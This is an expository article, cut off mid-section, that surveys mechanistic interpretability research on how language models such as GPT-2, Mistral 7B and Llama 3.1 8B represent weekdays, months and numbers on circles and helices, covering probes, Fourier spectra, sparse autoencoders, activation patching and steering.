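# Circular and periodic representations of weekdays, months and numbers in language models

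## What does it mean to represent a quantity on a circle?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It represents information internally as long lists of numbers, in which some quantities have a circular layout. The seven days of the week sit in calendar order around a ring, as do the twelve months. Whole numbers lie partly along a line, in order of size, and partly on several rings. On one of these rings, 7, 17 and 27 share a place because they end in the same digit.

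This research belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior. Circles drew attention because much of the field had assumed that a model represents each concept along one straight direction. They also raised the harder question of whether a model that has such a circle uses it to calculate. Most of the detailed evidence comes from small open models of 2019 to 2024, such as GPT-2, GPT-J, Mistral 7B and the Llama 3 family, whose internals anyone can inspect and edit. These models are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, and a finding in one may not hold in another.

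### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and models differ in how they cut numbers. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) compared Llama 3 8B, which has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, with Mistral 7B, which splits numbers into single digits. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied models including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which have single tokens for whole numbers up to 361 and 557 respectively. So "the representation of 375" means the state of one token in Llama. In Mistral it usually means the state of the last of three tokens, by which point the model has had a chance to combine the digits.

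Each token starts out as a fixed list of numbers, its embedding, which the model looks up in a table. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms what is present at a single token. Both add their output to the list instead of replacing it:

h(layer) = h(layer − 1) + attention output + MLP output

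This running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction.

An activation often has thousands of entries, so it is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. Plotting a set of activations along two of its principal components gives a two-dimensional picture. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J the numbers 0 to 99 fall roughly in order of size along the first component. When they included three-digit numbers, a sharp break appeared at 100.

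The picture can mislead, though. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) usually found its calendar circles in the second and third components, because the first mostly tracked how strongly the feature was active. Chris Olah warned in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that variation outside the first few components, which looks like noise, may be essential to the true geometry.

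### The circular code

Take a whole number n and choose a period T, the number of steps after which the pattern should repeat. The circular code turns n into a pair of numbers:

(cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T)

These are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1. Adding 1 to n moves the point 360/T degrees around the circle, so after T steps it returns to where it started, as a clock's hour hand does after 12 hours (T = 12).

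With T = 10, each step is 36 degrees. The number 7 lands at 252 degrees, the point (−0.31, −0.95). The numbers 17 and 27 land at the same point, at 612 and 972 degrees, after one and two more full turns. Numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by T form a residue class. The code records only this class, so 7 and 997 have the same representation, but it handles wrap-around, the step from the end of a cycle back to its start. The distance from 9 to 0 is 0.62, the same as from 0 to 1, while 2 and 7 are a full diameter apart. Weekdays need T = 7, with steps of about 51 degrees, and months need T = 12, with steps of 30 degrees.

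Shorter periods give coarser information. With T = 2 the sine is always zero and the "circle" shrinks to two points, one for even numbers and one for odd. With T = 5 there are five points, and 2 and 7 fall together. Each ring alone leaves the last digit open, but the pair settles it, since no two digits share both remainders:

| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
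| Remainder for T = 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder for T = 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Angle for T = 10 | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° | 216° | 252° | 288° | 324° |

An odd number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 must end in 7, so a model could in principle work out the last digit from circles with periods 2 and 5, without one for period 10.

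A single circle with period T = 100 gives each number from 0 to 99 its own point, but neighbors are only 3.6 degrees apart (a distance of 0.06 on a circle of radius 1), so an error of 1.8 degrees is enough to confuse 56 with 57. A second circle with T = 10 mostly solves this by giving the last digit. If the last digit is 7, for example, the remaining candidates are 36 degrees apart on the T = 100 circle, which leaves room for an error of almost 18 degrees.

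Levy and Geva ran into this limit when they tried to read numbers below 2,000 from activations of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B as positions on one big circle, where each step is 0.18 degrees. They got the exact number in fewer than 1% of cases. When they used a separate ten-step circle for each digit, they recovered all the digits about 91% of the time. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, similarly found that waves with different periods played different roles in the output scores of a GPT-2-XL model further trained on addition. For 15 + 93, the wave with period 520 raised the scores of numbers near 108 without peaking exactly there, and the short waves separated 108 from its neighbors.

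### Probes

A linear probe predicts some property from activations by multiplying each entry by a weight, adding up the results, and adding a constant. Researchers fit the weights on activations whose correct answer they know, and should then test the probe on activations they didn't use for fitting. A magnitude probe is a linear probe that predicts a number's size as one value along a single direction.

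A circular probe is a pair of linear probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine of the quantity's angle. Their outputs give a point, which need not lie exactly on the circle. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) recovers a digit from the point's angle θ by computing θ · 10/2π. If the two probes return (−0.25, −0.90), the angle is about 254 degrees, or 4.44 radians, which gives 7.07, so the digit is 7.

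Seven points can span six dimensions, and an activation has far more than six, so a linear map can usually send seven weekday activations to any seven places in the plane, including the corners of a regular heptagon. A good fit on those seven points alone would therefore not show that the model represents weekdays on a circle. Engels and colleagues guarded against this by first reducing the activations to their top five principal components. Barez and colleagues also recommend control tasks, in which the same probe is trained on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels means little.

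### Two senses of "linear"

Circular representations challenged the linear representation hypothesis. In its one-dimensional form, the hypothesis holds that every concept has one direction in activation space, that an activation's position along this direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and that the whole activation is approximately a sum of such directions, each scaled by its strength. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. They list the calendar circles among the counterexamples to the strong version. The circles are consistent with the weak version, but it is hard to say what could refute it. According to the survey, the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" first appeared in a 1976 cognitive science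 paper on whether people encode numerical samples along an imaginary number line.

Whether a circle is "linear" depends on which of two meanings is intended. A circle lies in a plane spanned by two directions, and reading a position along either direction is a linear operation, so two linear probes can recover the cosine and the sine. But no single direction puts the circle's points in order. On the T = 10 ring, measuring each digit along the direction of 0 gives 0.81 for both 1 and 9, 0.31 for both 2 and 8, and so on down to −1 for 5. Tilting the direction slightly breaks the ties, but the order is then 0, 1, 9, 2, 8, 3, 7, 4, 6, 5, because the readings still fall along one half of the ring and rise along the other.

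Engels and colleagues use "linear" in the narrow sense in their title. They explain in a footnote that the circles are linear in that they occupy a low-dimensional flat subspace, but non-linear in that the subspace has more than one dimension. Olah concedes in Anthropic's update that his team's earlier definition conflated the two ideas. He prefers to keep "linear" for representations that combine by addition and grow in intensity by scaling. A circle can meet both conditions if the angle carries the meaning and the distance from the center carries the intensity. "Tuesday" is then still a direction, and a probe that tests only for Tuesday works as before. On this reading, the circles cause few problems for interpretability research, since most of its tools depend on addition and scaling.

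### Reading a Fourier spectrum

To fit a circular probe, one has to choose the period in advance. The discrete Fourier transform instead tests a whole range of periods at once. Line up the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in order and follow a single entry of the list from one number to the next. The result is a series of 1,000 values, much like a temperature record with one reading per hour. The transform splits the series into waves that complete 0, 1, 2 or more full cycles over the range. With x(n) for the embedding of n and N for the count of numbers, the wave with k cycles has the coefficient

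F(k) = (1/√N) Σ x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N)

and the period N/k. Its real and imaginary parts record how far the series follows a cosine and a sine of that period, and together they make up a Fourier component. Squaring the size of F(k) and summing over all entries of the embedding gives the power at that period. A Fourier spike is a period whose power stands out from that of its neighbors. With 1,000 numbers, a spike at k = 100 means a pattern that repeats every 10 steps, and one at k = 500 a pattern that alternates between even and odd.

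Zhou and colleagues took the Fourier transform of GPT-2-XL's embeddings of the numbers up to 520 and found spikes at periods 10, 5, 2.5 and 2. The spike at 2.5 may look odd, but any pattern that repeats every 10 steps, whatever its shape, breaks down into waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. A model that gave each last digit its own arbitrary vector would produce all of these spikes without any circle, so a spike is evidence that the embeddings repeat, but not that they form a circle.

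Long periods are harder to interpret. A straight line has no period, but the transform has to express it as a sum of waves, most of them long. A large value at period 100 may therefore come partly from the ordering of numbers by size. Kantamneni and Tegmark were wary of long periods for their generalized helix, a model of number representations as one straight direction plus several rings. They still included 100, partly because its magnitude was large and partly because people count in tens.

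A spike also doesn't guarantee that the remainder can be decoded. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Convergent Evolution* that the power at a period and its harmonics depends only on how far apart the average embeddings of the residue classes are. If the embeddings within each class are spread widely enough, the classes overlap and a linear probe does barely better than chance.

### Patching and steering

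If a circular probe reads the weekday from an activation without error, the information is present, but the model may not use it. As Barez and colleagues point out, an activation can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) documents such a mismatch in vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately from the tokens that covered the objects, yet altering those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, altering the tokens flipped the answer even though the probes recovered little. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch for calendar questions in Llama-3.1-8B, where a clear circle appeared, but not at the place where the model does the sum.

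To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and observe the output. Activation patching does this by replacing all or part of an activation with the corresponding values from another prompt. For example, researchers can run the prompt "Two days from Friday is" and save the activation at "Friday" in one layer. They then run "Two days from Monday is", replacing the activation at "Monday" in the same layer with the saved one. If the answer moves from Wednesday toward Sunday, the activation carried the day that the model used. Researchers usually measure the shift in logits and repeat the test across layers and token positions.

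*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Inserting an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behavior, and the reverse tests whether it is necessary. Neither result implies the other. Restoring one component does nothing if the model also needs another, and breaking one does nothing if the model has a backup. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that a component isn't involved. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, goes too far in treating an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

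Patching a whole activation copies everything in it, not only the circular part. To test the circle alone, Engels and colleagues replaced the circular part with the ideal point for the new weekday or month and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts.

Steering means adding a chosen vector to an activation to push the output in a predicted direction. For a concept with one direction, such as a model's tendency to refuse requests, the same vector can work for every prompt. On a circle, the vector depends on the starting point, because moving from Monday to Tuesday takes a different direction from moving from Thursday to Friday. Feucht and colleagues used their probes to read the current sine and cosine, calculated the angle of the number they wanted, and added a vector that would move the activation to that angle. If the output changes to match, the representation has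 a causal influence on it. Barez and colleagues don't go as far as calling that an explanation, since the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

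## How do language models arrange weekdays and months?

An early hint that language models use circles came from how GPT-2 represents a token's place in its input, not from how it represents weekdays, months or anything else the text is about. GPT-2 has a table with one learned vector for each of the 1,024 positions a token can occupy, and it adds the matching vector to the token's embedding. *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Yedidia, 2023) reported that these vectors lie on a helix in GPT-2 small. Three dimensions account for about 90% of their variance, and within those three the vectors wind around a ring while also moving forward. Yedidia pointed out that a human designer might record the position in just one of the vector's 768 entries, which would put all the vectors on a straight line. Of the nine GPT-2 models Yedidia plotted, all but GPT-2 XL showed a clear helix.

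Another hint came from *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023), a study of attention heads (the units of an attention module) that turn an item into the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". The paper broke down the vectors that one such head in Pythia-1.4B works on and found ten directions, one for each last digit. The direction for 2 appears in "2", "32" and "172", but also in "February", "second" and "twelve". Subtracting the direction for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head produce "eighth". When the new digit was higher than the old one, such swaps worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. They failed for weekdays and letters. So months in Pythia-1.4B have a place in a count by tens, which doesn't fit a year of twelve months. The paper also treated the ten digits as separate directions, not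 as points on a circle.

### Splitting activations with a sparse autoencoder

Engels and colleagues searched for multi-dimensional shapes systematically. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. For an activation x it computes

f = ReLU(E · x)

x̂ = D · f

The matrix E turns the activation into a much longer list f, whose entries are the latents, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. Each latent has its own dictionary vector, which is a column of D. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its latent. Training minimizes

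‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (penalty on f)

The penalty grows with the number or size of the non-zero latents. After training, only a few latents are active for any one token, and people can often tell what a latent represents from the texts that activate it. For GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues used autoencoders trained by Joseph Bloom, with roughly 25,000 latents in layer 7. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own autoencoders on more than a billion tokens, each with 65,536 latents, for layers 8, 16 and 24 of the model's 32.

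This design gives each latent a single direction, and a ring needs two. Two perpendicular dictionary vectors could describe the ring's plane, but the penalty on the sum of the latents discourages this solution. A point on the ring halfway between the two vectors needs 0.71 of each, giving a penalty of 1.41, while a single vector pointing straight at it gives a penalty of 1. Training therefore tends to produce many vectors that point to different places around the ring.

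Engels and colleagues trained tiny autoencoders on points from a single circle. With two latents, the autoencoder had to use both for every point. With ten, the dictionary vectors spread out around the circle and only some latents were active at a time. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that an autoencoder can slightly reduce its total loss on a circle by covering it with more latents.

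### From latents to a ring of days

If many dictionary vectors lie around one ring, neighboring vectors point in similar directions, so grouping similar vectors should recover the ring. Engels and colleagues measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. In Mistral 7B, they linked each dictionary vector to the two most similar ones, cut every link below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. On a flat ring with seven evenly spaced vectors, one per weekday, Monday and Tuesday would have a similarity of 0.62 and Monday and Wednesday −0.22, but links between neighboring days would still connect the whole week. With only four evenly spaced vectors, neighbors would have a similarity of 0, so the method would cut their links and miss the ring.

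The procedure gave roughly 2,700 clusters, each containing 2 to 1,000 latents. For GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues used spectral clustering, a standard method, and set the number of clusters to 1,000.

For each cluster, they then ran a large set of activations through the autoencoder and set every latent outside the cluster to zero, which left only the part of each activation that the cluster reconstructs. They dropped the tokens that activated none of the cluster's latents and inspected plots of the principal components of the rest. To check the procedure, they ran it on artificial ten-dimensional data in which every point lay on one of two circles in separate planes, and it recovered both circles almost exactly.

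In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, one cluster showed the seven days in order around a ring, another the twelve months, and a third the years of the 20th century. Layer 8 of Mistral 7B also had weekday and month clusters, with "weekend" tokens between Saturday and Sunday and the names of seasons among the months, such as "winter" between December and January. The clustering used no calendar information, so the order must come from the activations, although people picked these plots out of hundreds.

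### Is the ring really one feature?

A two-dimensional plot can also show two unrelated features side by side. Engels and colleagues therefore defined when a feature with several dimensions is more than a bundle of simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two parts, a and b, in either of these ways:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b). Latitude and longitude are an example: they often appear together, but they are two separate facts about a place.
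- The feature is a mixture of cases that never overlap, and in one of these cases b is always zero. An example is the breed of a dog, with one direction per breed and only one active at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it in either way. A ring is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other however one turns the axes, and no straight line contains much of the ring. For example, a point at the far right must have a height near zero, while a point in the horizontal middle must be at the top or bottom.

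Real activations never meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one coordinate reveals about the other, and the minimum runs over all rotations. In practice they tried 1,000 angles and estimated I by counting points in a 40-by-40 grid. Despite its name, a high separability index means that the feature is hard to separate. The ε-mixture index is

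M(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε · √E[(v · f + c)²] )

where the maximum runs over all directions v and offsets c. It amounts to laying a thin straight band over the plot so that it catches as many points as possible. With ε = 0.1, the band reaches a tenth of the points' typical distance from its center line to either side. If one band catches most of the points, the feature is probably a mixture. In tests on artificial data, the best band caught 64% of the points of a likely mixture and 18% of the points of a shape that was unlikely to be one. Weekdays have a handicap here. If the seven days were exact points and equally common, a band could always run through two of them and catch at least 29% of the data, however perfect the heptagon.

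For each of GPT-2's 1,000 clusters, Engels and colleagues computed both scores, S and M, on the planes of components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5. They averaged the results and ranked the clusters by S · (1 − M). The weekday cluster came 9th, the 20th-century years 15th and the months 28th. When they ranked the clusters by each score separately and took the better rank, weekdays came 8th and years 12th, but months fell to 105th.

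The researchers had already found these three clusters by eye, so the ranks show that the scores agree with human judgment. They don't show that anyone would have found the clusters from the scores alone, since the top of the list also contains, for example, a cluster for the word "such". Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and doesn't depend on the effects of editing the activation, and that the scores give only a degree of reducibility, which may be subjective.

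### A cone, and where it appears

Strength usually takes up the first principal component of these clusters and the ring the second and third, and a simple formula shows what shape this makes. Let s be the strength of the feature, θ the angle of the day, r the radius of the ring, and a, u and v three perpendicular directions. The weekday part of an activation is then roughly

s · (a + r cos θ · u + r sin θ · v)

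All seven days share the direction a. As the strength s grows, a point moves further along a and further out from it, so the points for Monday form a ray that starts at zero. The seven rays outline a cone, which is how Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of the whole shape. If s varies more than anything else, a becomes the first principal component, and the ring appears only in a view along the cone's axis.

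Which components contain the circle can depend on the prompts. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) used prompts that named a time and a day. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component then followed the clock time, and the weekday ring was again in the second and third. When all the prompts ask for a calendar sum, the circle fills the top two components at many layers, but not all.

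Leask, Bussmann and Nanda (2024), in *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, reproduced the weekday result one layer later in GPT-2, using the dictionary vectors. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, saw the weekdays form a cycle midway through Llama 3.1 8B, in a plot made without an autoencoder.

| Model | Layer | What the researchers plotted | Pattern | Source |
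|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7 | Part of the activation from one cluster of latents | Weekdays, months, years 1900–1999 | Engels and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | 8 | Dictionary vectors of weekday latents | Weekdays | Leask and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | Part of the activation from one cluster of latents | Weekdays, months | Engels and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | Many, most clearly shown at 30 | Activation at the day in a calendar sum | Weekdays | Engels and colleagues |
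| Llama 3 8B | Many, most clearly shown at 5 | Activation at the month in a calendar sum | Months | Engels and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | Activations from prompts that differ in the day | Weekdays | Bhalla and colleagues |

GPT-2 has clear circles even though it gets almost all calendar sums wrong.

### Loops that leave the plane

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found that the weekday and month rings aren't flat, unlike the circular cross-section of a cone. They extracted the weekday and month parts of Mistral 7B's layer 8 activations as Engels and colleagues did, then scaled each one to length 1 to remove differences in strength. Seen from above, the rings looked the same as before, but a three-dimensional plot showed that the points also wove up and down along the third component, which the earlier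 two-dimensional plots didn't show.

Modell and colleagues' working hypothesis is that a model might bend a ring this way because each extra dimension lets later layers read off more functions of the month directly. Each layer starts by taking linear readouts of the activation, and a linear readout of a flat ring can only produce one broad wave around the year. It can be high in winter and low in summer, for example, but not high in December alone.

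Their theory also predicts the shapes of these representations. They treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as the days of the year, where distance is counted the shorter way around the calendar. If activations match these values one to one and continuously, a cycle must become a closed loop, and a stretch of time must become an open curve, however much it bends. If cosine similarity also falls with distance in a regular way for nearby values, lengths along the curve are proportional to the distances between the values.

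The years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small are a useful comparison with weekdays and months because they don't repeat. They look circular in the two-dimensional plot by Engels and colleagues, but Modell and colleagues describe them as a single bent curve in three dimensions. Positions along the curve have a rank correlation of over 0.99 with the true order, though recent years are further apart. A scale of log(2019 − year) fits much better than an even one, with a correlation of 0.99 between distances on the scale and along the curve. On this scale, the step from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times as long as the step from 1900 to 1909. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so the spacing seems to depend on how long before the model's release each year was. Modell and colleagues chose this scale after an even one had failed, so the fit describes the data more than it confirms a prediction.

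Their other two examples come from OpenAI's text-embedding-large-3, a model that turns a text into a single vector of 3,072 numbers rather than generating text. The dates from 1 January to 31 December formed a loop, and distances along it matched the calendar well (correlation 0.97). Color names formed a loop in the order of the color wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red, but distances along it matched the wheel less closely.

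Both loops emerged only after the researchers reduced the vectors to their first few principal components. The remaining components often showed clear structure too, so the simple calendar or color wheel is probably only part of what these vectors encode. The approach also requires guessing the right shape beforehand, which is easy for dates and hard for emotions. Noise can make the estimated distances badly wrong by creating a shortcut between two parts of a curve.

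### Do sparse autoencoders recover rings or break them up?

Engels and colleagues found very little besides calendar features in their search. They inspected roughly 500 of the GPT-2 clusters by hand and reported three as interesting. Among roughly 2,000 clusters from Mistral 7B, they found only weekdays and months to be both clearly irreducible and interesting. They leave open whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, whether their clustering was too weak, or whether they failed to understand some of the high-scoring clusters.

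Bhalla and colleagues give a reason to distrust the clustering. They distinguish several ways in which an autoencoder can handle a curved shape. In capture, the ideal case, a small fixed group of latents covers the whole shape, and all of them are active for every point on it. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch, with little overlap. In dilution, which lies between the two, many latents overlap and no small group accounts for the shape.

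In artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, latents captured the shapes best when about four were active per point. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with more they became diluted.

They then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how many latents it takes to reconstruct shapes such as the weekday ring, the years and the colors. Reconstruction quality kept improving long after the number of latents exceeded the shape's number of dimensions, which is the mark of dilution. On the weekday ring, individual latents specialized in single days, so the ring appears in their combined output but not in any one latent. For the years, many autoencoders had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that responded to the decade.

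This matters for the clustering step, because latents that cover distant parts of a shape need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents, using the three most important latents each for weekdays, colors and temperature. Cosine similarity between dictionary vectors, which Engels and colleagues had used, failed to separate the three groups. Measures of which latents are active together did better. One of the two best was an Ising model, a statistical model from physics that estimates whether two latents tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for the influence of all the others. A strong tendency in either direction is a sign that the two latents belong to the same shape. A comparison of nine latents is weak evidence, and Engels and colleagues did find the weekday ring in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B using cosine similarity.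 But the comparison suggests that a model may contain shapes that the earlier search missed.

The Ising method found a new curved shape in Llama 3.1 8B that tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of regrouping a workaround, because it can only be as good as the latents it starts from.

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove that if only one latent may be active at a time, the number of dictionary vectors needed to cover a two-dimensional feature such as a ring grows at least in proportion to the desired precision. Halving the error therefore roughly doubles the minimum number of vectors. They propose an autoencoder in which each unit has several directions and the sparsity rule applies to whole units.

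In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, among 77 latents of an ordinary autoencoder that respond to month names, the 12 most important carried only 28% of the activity. Among 8 units of the new autoencoder, the top two carried 67%, and the strongest one alone contained all twelve months in a complete ring. But in matched comparisons on GPT-2, the new autoencoders reconstructed activations less accurately than ordinary ones.

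## Is the weekday circle continuous or seven separate points?

Researchers draw the weekday circle through seven clusters of points. In the plots that Engels and colleagues made from GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the clusters sit near the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighboring days except the odd token such as "weekend". On a clock face, the point halfway between 3 and 4 means half past three. If the weekday circle is continuous in the same way, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should also have a meaning, perhaps midnight or equal uncertainty between the two days. Otherwise the model has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a ring, and steering along the circle passes through activations that have no meaning.

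### Early and late in the day

Engels and colleagues don't require a multidimensional feature to be continuous, but a circle with points between the days would be harder to dismiss as seven separate cases. They therefore gave Mistral 7B short texts such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for all seven days. They projected the layer 30 activations onto the first two principal components of the activations for the plain day names. The "very early" points lay toward the previous day and the "very late" points toward the next one. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect.

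The plot includes only words related to time, so it can't rule out that almost any phrase in front of a day would shift that day's point. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the shift.

Another experiment, on layer 5 of Mistral 7B, did test points between the days. It replaced the circular part of the activation with points at 100 different angles and at distances of up to twice the circle's radius from its center. The model's top answer to a calendar question depended mainly on the angle. But the experiment recorded only the top answer, which would divide the circle into seven wedges whether the probabilities changed gradually or abruptly between two days.

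### A curve through the days

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made the fullest case for continuity in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, where a manifold is a smooth curve or surface in the space of activations. They gave 49 questions, such as "What day is two days after Monday?", to Llama 3.1 8B and read the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. The model is about to answer at that point, so their circle arranges the days it is about to name, not the days in the questions.

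To fit the curve, they reduced the activations to 64 principal components and averaged those of all questions with the same answer, which gave seven points. They assigned each point an angle based on its position on the first two components, then joined the points with a periodic cubic spline. Between neighboring days, each of the 64 coordinates is a cubic polynomial in the angle. The pieces meet with the same slope and curvature, including where the last joins the first, so the closed curve has no corners. It passes exactly through the seven averages, but the interpolation rule determines everything in between because there are no data there.

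The researchers also fitted a curve to the model's outputs. Each output was a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens. They took the square root of each probability, which turns a standard measure of distance between distributions into ordinary distance. The outputs also form a ring. When the model answers Monday, it gives Sunday and Tuesday more probability than Thursday, according to *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between activations.

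Wurgaft and colleagues then steered the model from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and averaged the output over 16 prompts. On the way from Monday to Friday, the curve moved probability to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday, and finally Friday. The straight line, which cuts across the inside of the ring, made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbors. Near the midpoint, tokens that aren't days at all sometimes outranked every day. To measure how unnatural an output distribution p was, they compared it with the nearest distribution q on the curve of normal outputs:

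D(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢ · qᵢ)

This is zero when the two are identical. Its total along the path was 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the straight line. For months, the totals were 0.36 and 1.09. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because steering in a straight line overwrote the whole activation, while steering along the curve changed only the 64 components.

They also worked backward, choosing a path along the output curve and using an optimizer to search for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line, and the resulting path followed the activation curve much better than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match). Bhalla and colleagues also report smooth steering between the average activations of different days.

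When researchers move activations in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B to a point on the circle between Monday and Tuesday, the model's output also falls between Monday and Tuesday. The experiments do not show whether the model ever puts activations there itself, or whether moving them there in an early layer would have the same effect.

### Steps at layer 2

Gupta and colleagues accept that the days form a ring and ask whether the arcs between them mean anything. They argue that the arcs are meaningful only if activations between two days occur on real inputs and affect the output as an intermediate value would.

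They fitted the same kind of curve to Llama 3.1 8B, but at the token that names the day, and as early as layer 2. Early layers, they reasoned, hold the day as a concept, while late ones hold the model's next output. Their prompts were sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train." After such a sentence, the seven day names have only 2% of the probability for the next token, compared with 74% after a calendar question. This matters because a model that has to answer with one of seven words may look discrete for that reason alone. To steer, they added the difference between a point on the curve and the average for the day in the sentence:

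new activation = old activation + curve(u) − average(day)

The number u runs from 0 to 1 around the ring. Steering at layer 2 in equal steps of u hardly changed the output near each day but changed it quickly between days, so the response looked like a staircase with seven steps. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response. The staircase became more pronounced from one layer to the next, so it develops inside the network and not only in the final conversion to probabilities.

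They found the same contrast with the calendar questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. But that comparison changes both the layer and the day being steered. The answer isn't yet present at the last token in layer 2, so the early test had to steer the day named in the question, while the late test steered the day in the answer. Steering the day in the question gave the correct new answer about 70% of the time through layer 14, falling to 0% by layer 22. Steering the day in the answer had no effect until layer 18 and succeeded 83% of the time by layer 31.

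Smooth steering at layer 28 is therefore weak evidence for a continuous representation. With only a few layers left, mixing two activations tends to mix the two outputs, whatever the concept. The earlier test is more informative because the rest of the network still has to compute with the intermediate position.

Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity directly by computing the Jacobian, which lists how much each entry of the layer-28 activation changes when each entry of the layer-2 activation changes slightly. They calculated overall sensitivity as the square root of the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries, at 56 positions around the ring and at 17 distances from the center. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, and each stretched inward and outward like the spoke of a wheel.

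The next table gives the sensitivity at points between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days, for small changes in different directions. A value of 1 means the two sensitivities are equal.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the circle | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Toward or away from the center | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction unrelated to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
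| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The first row shows the staircase again. The other rows better test whether points on the arcs are unusual for the model, and they show a modest effect in Llama and Mistral and none in GPT-2 XL.

### Looking for something between the days

The remaining tests, all in Llama 3.1 8B, don't depend on sensitivity. In the first, Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}." for 22 clock times and all seven days, and recorded the activation at the day. Clock time varied along its own axis, at 88 degrees to the leading plane of the weekday circle, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside that plane.

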